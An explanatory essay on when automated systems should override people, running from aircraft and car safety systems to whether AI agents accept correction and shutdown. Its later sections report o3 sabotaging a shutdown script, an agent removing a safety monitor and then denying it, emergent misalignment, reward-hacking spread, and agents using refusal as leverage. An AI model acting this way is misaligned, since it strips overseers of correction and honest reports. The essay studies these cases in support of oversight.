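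The pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used. Another crew had done this on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. But the Lion Air pilots' manuals did not cover MCAS, and the crew that crashed never identified the problem. The NTSB notes that Boeing had told all operators about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

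How much the pilots' actions mattered is still disputed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human behaviour. KNKT did consider this. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer and KNKT found the assumption incorrect. Boeing relied on pilots to protect against a faulty sensor, so it needed to know how they would respond when several alarms were sounding and they did not understand the control system.

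Relying on one sensor also made it likely that an activation would be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airliner needs MCAS once in ten million flights and the sensor fails once in a million. Ten out of eleven activations would then be false. If MCAS required two independent sensors to agree, false activations would almost disappear.

Boeing has since redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can correct by pulling on the control column. Pilots can therefore override it without first working out which system is pushing the nose down.

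### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Three-quarters of deaths in F-16 fighters happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The pilot may have blacked out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or been concentrating on a target. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls.

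The ground-collision avoidance system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It acts only when the escape path is about to come too close to the ground.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, with its wings already level. If it pulls up at 5 g, it loses roughly 140 metres before it stops descending. A system that pulls up automatically can therefore wait until the aircraft is 140 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. If it acted three seconds earlier, at 440 metres, it might interrupt a dive the pilot was making on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when it has to.

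The pilot can still override the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), as Defence Blog notes, but seldom has a reason to. By the time the system acts, a pilot who knew where the ground was would normally have pulled up. Waiting this long reduces false alarms and makes it likely that a pilot who has not reacted is in trouble.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one of these pilots, who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre before the system rolled the aircraft upright. Nobody can be sure that every pilot counted would have crashed without it, but an unconscious one very probably would have.

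The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both of its figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths. Neither organisation's count of saves covers needless activations, which a full record would include.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in cars follows the same idea, but its sensors are less reliable and the traffic is heavier. A camera or radar detects a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, the car warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver does too little. In most cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering away or pressing the accelerator firmly.

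A car's program cannot always wait to brake until the driver can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles an hour. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise hit the vehicle. But a driver who can move sideways at 5 m/s² needs only about 0.9 seconds to swerve two metres. A car that brakes in time to stop may therefore interrupt a driver who was about to swerve. If it waits until swerving is no longer possible, it will still hit the vehicle at over 10 metres per second.

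The gap between the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve widens with speed, because the time needed to stop grows while the time needed to swerve hardly changes. At 62 miles an hour, the car has to brake more than 1.7 seconds before impact, when the object is nearly 50 metres away and an alert driver could still choose to swerve.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has prevented many crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with AEB and a collision warning ran into the vehicle in front half as often as similar cars without them. The warning alone reduced these crashes by 27%, so much of the benefit seems to come from letting the car brake by itself. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers and the US government, estimated in 2025 that AEB had reduced such crashes by 49% in cars from model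 years 2015 to 2023, ranging from 46% for the oldest to 52% for the newest.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lights. The 2025 study found a reduction of only 9%. AEB has helped least on unlit roads, where drivers also see worst and most need it.

False activations can cause crashes too, because the driver behind may not expect a car to brake when the road ahead is clear. In 2021 Tesla recalled more than 11,000 cars after a software update that could trigger false collision warnings or sudden braking. Crash studies partly account for this harm when they count how often other vehicles hit a car from behind, but they don't count the drivers who switch the system off because it frightened them.

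The United States will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029, under a rule NHTSA adopted in May 2024. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. The rule also includes tests for false activation, such as driving over a steel plate in the road.

NHTSA (2024) clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, but rejected carmakers' other requests. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) then delayed the effective date of those amendments. A carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The law firm Nelson Mullins' review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, notes that the 2029 deadline will stand unless someone acts to change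 it.

### Handing control back to the driver

Some cars drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. This fits the view that the person should have the final say, but that view assumes the person can act in time.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres in that time. The averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device, or looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when the request to take over came by sound or vibration.

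Drivers with no emergency to deal with take longer still. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton told 26 people in a simulator to take back control when they felt ready. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 when they were reading. A designer who allowed only the median time would give half the drivers too little.

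A driver can have hands on the wheel without being in control. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but checked the next lane less often and braked more. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. These drivers, like the remote staff who respond to requests from robotaxis, had to work out what was happening before they could make a good decision.

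International rules for cars that let drivers look away on motorways assign control according to how much time there is to act. The car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over, and it must bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

Most partly automated cars on sale require the driver to watch the road throughout so that they are ready to take over, but the automation makes it easier to stop watching. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within seconds, but over time they learned how long they could look away before the next warning. The institute also found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes,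 though it did find evidence that automatic emergency braking does.

### When the machine should win

As in Horvitz's rule for when a program should act, the machine should step in when the expected harm it would prevent is greater than the expected harm it would cause by mistake. If a crash would be 100 times as bad as a false activation, the machine should act when the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. If a false activation could be as bad as the emergency, that chance has to exceed 50%. The person's behaviour is also evidence. A pilot who does nothing in a dive may be unconscious, but one who deliberately cancels the pull-up probably has information that the machine lacks.

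| | Time to act | Sensing | A false activation usually causes | How the person can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Tens of seconds | Data from both aircraft | A needless climb or descent | By not following it, against the rules |
| Original MCAS | Varies | One sensor | Repeated dives, possibly a crash | Cut the power to the motor |
| Auto GCAS | A second or two | Position and a terrain map | A brief, hard pull-up | Use the override |
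| AEB | A second or two | Camera, radar or both | Sudden braking | Steer or accelerate |

Auto GCAS fits the second answer best. It does one thing, acts when a person would be too late, and leaves a conscious pilot in charge. The case for AEB is nearly as strong for collisions between cars, but weaker for pedestrians at night. MCAS also had a narrow task, but its sensing was poor, its mistakes were dangerous, and the pilots did not know how to stop it.

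TCAS fits this pattern less well. Pilots have more time than in a dive, yet the rule takes away most of their freedom to disagree because another crew is relying on them to go the other way. A pilot who reverses a TCAS command can defeat the other crew's correct response, whereas ignoring Auto GCAS mainly endangers one aircraft. Automatic landing is another exception, since the flight may have many minutes left. The machine takes over because the pilots may be unable to fly, so it should give control back if they show that they can.

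How the driver cancels automatic braking also matters. A driver who presses the accelerator while the car is braking may have seen that the road is clear, but some drivers press it when they mean to brake. A separate button would show intent more clearly, though few people could find it within a second. The better choice depends on how often drivers confuse the pedals compared with how often the car brakes unnecessarily, and carmakers could measure both.

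## Whether yielding in single actions amounts to accepting human authority

The corridor robot Minnie moved aside for everyone it met, but this didn't show whether it would accept correction. Minnie was too simple to refuse, and its engineers could rewrite its program or switch it off whenever they liked. More capable machines might be able to obstruct people who try to stop or retrain them, so it would help to know in advance which ones will. Giving way in everyday encounters may not show this, even though it is tempting to trust a robot that waits at every door more than a car that pushes into junctions.

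### Yielding to many, obeying few

A machine may yield to a person to coordinate with them, because the person knows more, or because the person has the authority to decide. Only the last of these reasons has much to do with accepting correction. When a driverless car takes its turn at a four-way stop, it goes ahead of a driver who has no authority over it. If a police officer signals it to stop, it should stop, even if it has the right of way. A Waymo got this wrong when it edged towards a gap in a police traffic break.

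A delivery robot in Florida must yield to every pedestrian on the pavement, but it should take orders from very few people. A passer-by has no right to make it open its lid or drive to a different house, and a robot that obeyed such orders would soon lose its cargo.

When an agent yields to a human who knows more, that is also little evidence that it accepts human authority. A coding agent that asks which time zone the company uses might still keep working if the user cancelled the report halfway through.

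People who may give an agent orders can hold different powers. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the mandate, a revocable permission to act on someone's behalf, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. Suppose a hospital rents a robot to carry medicines. The hospital can withdraw its permission, and the robot should then stop making deliveries, though it is still running. The vendor can switch it off. A visitor has neither power, even if the robot lets them through a doorway first.

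Ferreira argues that every agent, including one that acts for nobody, needs an identifiable owner who can shut it down. No experiments support this theory, but it shows that a machine can fail to accept authority in two ways. It might keep acting for a customer who has withdrawn permission, or it might resist the vendor's attempt to turn it off.

A robot stepping aside at a doorway is weak evidence that it would obey a stop order it disagrees with. Suppose half of all robots nearly always obey such orders, and the other half obey only 20% of the time. The obedient ones step aside in 95% of doorway encounters and the others in 90%, since stepping aside is easy for both. After watching a robot step aside 20 times, an observer should think it about 75% likely to be obedient. If the observer had instead watched it obey a single unwelcome stop order, the figure would be about 83%.

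Even 75% is on the high side, because it was calculated as if the 20 encounters were independent, and one line of code may have made the machine yield in all of them. A machine could also yield for a bad reason, such as expecting its owners to switch it off for being pushy. It would then have reason to keep yielding until they could no longer switch it off.

### Where the two problems overlap

Yielding and accepting correction are still arguably one problem. A car at a crossing and a robot in the off-switch game both have to estimate how people behave, how often they make mistakes and how much harm a wrong choice would do. Researchers have modeled both highway drivers and a person holding an off switch as noisily rational. A machine that is too sure it understands people may both cut in front of them and ignore their objections.

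Habits formed in single actions might also carry over to how an agent responds to human authority. A car that edges forward and sees other drivers back off could learn that persistence works. A coding agent could learn the same if its user rejects a plan twice and gives in when the agent proposes it a third time. This does little harm when they are choosing a font, but it would matter much more if the user were trying to take away the agent's access to a server.

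The argument from habit is much stronger for general-purpose models than for most of today's robots that give way in doorways, because how far a habit can spread depends on how the machine works. Minnie's rule for stepping aside had no connection to its power switch, so making the robot step aside more often could not have made it easier to turn off. A language model uses the same network to discuss fonts and to respond to a shutdown order, so training on one could change its behaviour on the other.

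### Where they differ

Yielding in single actions differs from accepting human authority because right-of-way is reciprocal. Two drivers with separate destinations give way to each other at different junctions, and neither is in charge. A company that retrains its model is not taking turns with it. Occasional refusal also makes sense when negotiating right-of-way, since a player who always yields in Sequential Chicken loses out every time. The same does not hold for shutdown, because an off switch that works only most of the time is faulty.

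Confidence should also affect the two decisions differently. A car that is sure the other driver has stopped should usually go, but a machine that is sure of its plan should still obey an order to stop. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that its plan is good, that stopping a good plan loses 1 unit of value, and that carrying out a bad one loses 100. By the agent's estimate, carrying on loses 0.1 on average and stopping loses about 1, so an agent that relied only on that estimate would ignore the order.

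Now suppose the developer has checked earlier cases and found that agents this confident were wrong 5% of the time. At that rate, carrying on loses 5 on average and stopping loses 0.95. The developer wants every such agent to stop, including the 95% that are right, because the other 5% can't tell that their estimates are faulty.

The agent and the developer make the same calculation with different inputs, which partly reconciles the two positions. Uncertainty explains why designers want machines to accept correction. But as Carey's robot with the sign error illustrates, designers can't let each machine use its own uncertainty to decide whether to accept correction.

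### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two large developers have published rules that separate everyday deference from accepting oversight. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the October 2026 version with the August one.

Each principle in the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a Root principle. Only OpenAI can set System principles, while developers can change Developer principles. A user can override a User principle by clearly saying so, and context alone can override a Guideline.

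The October version has a new Root principle on oversight. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and it must obey an order to pause or stop. It may not conceal relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, even indirectly. The principle also protects human control over future models. OpenAI reasons that the model's judgement may be wrong even when the model is confident. As 日本時事新聞 notes, the August version already prohibited the model from aiming to escape shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

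OpenAI treats side effects more flexibly than shutdown. The model needs explicit permission for any side effect that would burden the user much more than the request implies or affect other people worse than social norms allow. This rule was a Root principle in August and is now a User principle, so users can relax it, but they cannot excuse the model from accepting shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

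In ordinary decisions, the model should help people think without deciding for them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. It would break the rules by placing the order immediately or by flatly refusing. Milli and colleagues' robot, which brings coffee to a woman who has just asked for tea, would probably break the rules too. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants.

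The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a different approach but leads to similar behaviour. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Follow the purpose as well as the wording, in order of priority | Follow a business's reasonable instructions much as an employee would, while respecting users' basic interests |
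| Pausing | Get explicit permission for large side effects, and check when intentions are unclear | Avoid needless waiting, but take special care before destructive actions |
| Objecting | Use proper channels to dispute an authorised decision | Use legitimate channels, and refuse to take part in seriously unethical work |
| Oversight | Cooperate with correction and shutdown, even when confident | Do not undermine correction or shutdown, even when confident |

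Anthropic wants Claude to give human oversight a very high priority, generally above its other ethical values. This priority is not meant to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement, whereas another view holds that a machine should defer because it is unsure what people want. Anthropic hopes Claude will agree with the reasons for oversight, but wants it to accept correction even if it doesn't.

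Both documents limit whose orders the model must obey. OpenAI's principle covers authorised people, and Anthropic distinguishes its own official decisions from instructions given by someone who has stolen the model. A stranger who types "shut down" into a chat window may be entitled to end the conversation but not to retire the model. The model may not always be able to verify who is giving an order, so a company also needs an off switch that works without the model's agreement.

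The rules describe what the developers want, which may differ from what their models do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) adds that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An agent can follow many individual instructions and still undermine human oversight in this way.

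### Refusing like a guide dog

A guide dog's owner decides where to go, but a well-trained dog refuses if told to cross in front of a car. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Reuth Mirsky (2025) argues that machines that work with people should be able to do the same, because most are rigidly obedient even when obeying is unsafe or defeats the person's purpose.

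The dog has information its owner lacks, so its refusal fits the case for yielding to knowledge. The refusal also serves the owner's existing goal of crossing the road safely. A coding agent that refuses to delete a folder because it contains the only backup is in much the same position. It can explain the problem, and the user can then choose another folder or confirm the backup is no longer needed.

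A common reply is that refusing to act differs from taking over. The dog stays at the kerb but does not drag its owner to a destination it prefers. The coding agent may decline to delete the backup, but it should not lock the user out of the computer to protect the files. The person can still find out more, ask someone else or do the job by hand after a refusal, but may be unable to correct the machine after a takeover if it was wrong.

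This distinction also explains why a guide dog's disobedience is not a model for resisting shutdown. A machine that disobeys "go" stays where it is, while one that disobeys "stop" keeps acting against the person's wishes. The same confidence in its judgement could lead it to do either, but disobeying "stop" is much harder to undo.

The line between accepting human authority and overriding it is not always clear. Guide dogs learn to back away from traffic, taking their owner with them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further and takes the controls from a fighter pilot, but the air force approved this in advance for a narrow emergency, and the pilot can override it. A machine that takes control under an agreed rule is still acting with permission, unlike one that gives itself that emergency power.

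Stopping can also do harm. A coding agent that refuses to continue halfway through moving a database may leave customers without their records. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about before it starts, because stopping partway through could be worse than either finishing or never beginning. When an authorised person orders the stop, the agent can say what would break and ask whether to restore the old database first, but it should not keep working while it makes its case.

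Agents can use refusal to take control if people depend on them. Suppose agents that run a company's payroll refuse to pay anyone until the directors change a policy. They have only declined to act, but they are using the refusal to steer the company. Anthropic tries to rule this out by limiting conscientious objection to not taking part. OpenAI's ban on obstructing correction could cover some of the same cases, such as agents that stop work to prevent their own retraining.

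### Does training in deference spread?

Training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers recommended that AI rule over people.

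In a more relevant comparison from the same study, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, and the trained model did not become hostile. The code was just as flawed, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. If deference works the same way, the effects of training a model to step aside will depend on whether it learns to do so out of courtesy, for safety or because someone has authority over it.

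In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which bears more directly on shutdown, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating on small, mostly harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to suit a flawed scoring method. After this training, GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in other ways, including trying to avoid shutdown. Both studies began with misconduct, so they support the fear that one bad habit leads to others. Neither trained a model to give way in everyday encounters and then tested whether it would accept correction.

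Good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained to follow instructions, a series of maths problems and a warning that its computer would soon shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. One plausible explanation is that training had rewarded it more for finishing problems than for stopping. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but a user who saw only its maths work would have had no sign that it might resist being shut down.

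To test whether learning to yield in single actions makes a model more willing to accept human authority, researchers could train copies of one model to give way in simulated corridors and traffic, giving each copy a different reason to do so. A copy without this training would serve as a comparison. The researchers could then order each copy to stop partway through an unrelated task, when it was confident and close to finishing. Some of the orders should come from bystanders with no authority, because otherwise a model that had learned to obey everyone would get a perfect score.

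The training examples would need to be chosen carefully. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do little to teach a model what to do in hard cases. If an agent stops an action that is dangerous, illegal and opposed by its owner, any of the three could be the reason. Researchers would learn more from how it responds to an authorised order to stop that is inconvenient and, as far as the agent can tell, mistaken.

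They would also have to prevent the model from behaving well only because it suspects a test. OpenAI now tells its models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, partly so that safety measurements reflect behaviour in actual use. That instruction will help only if the models follow it, which testers can't assume.
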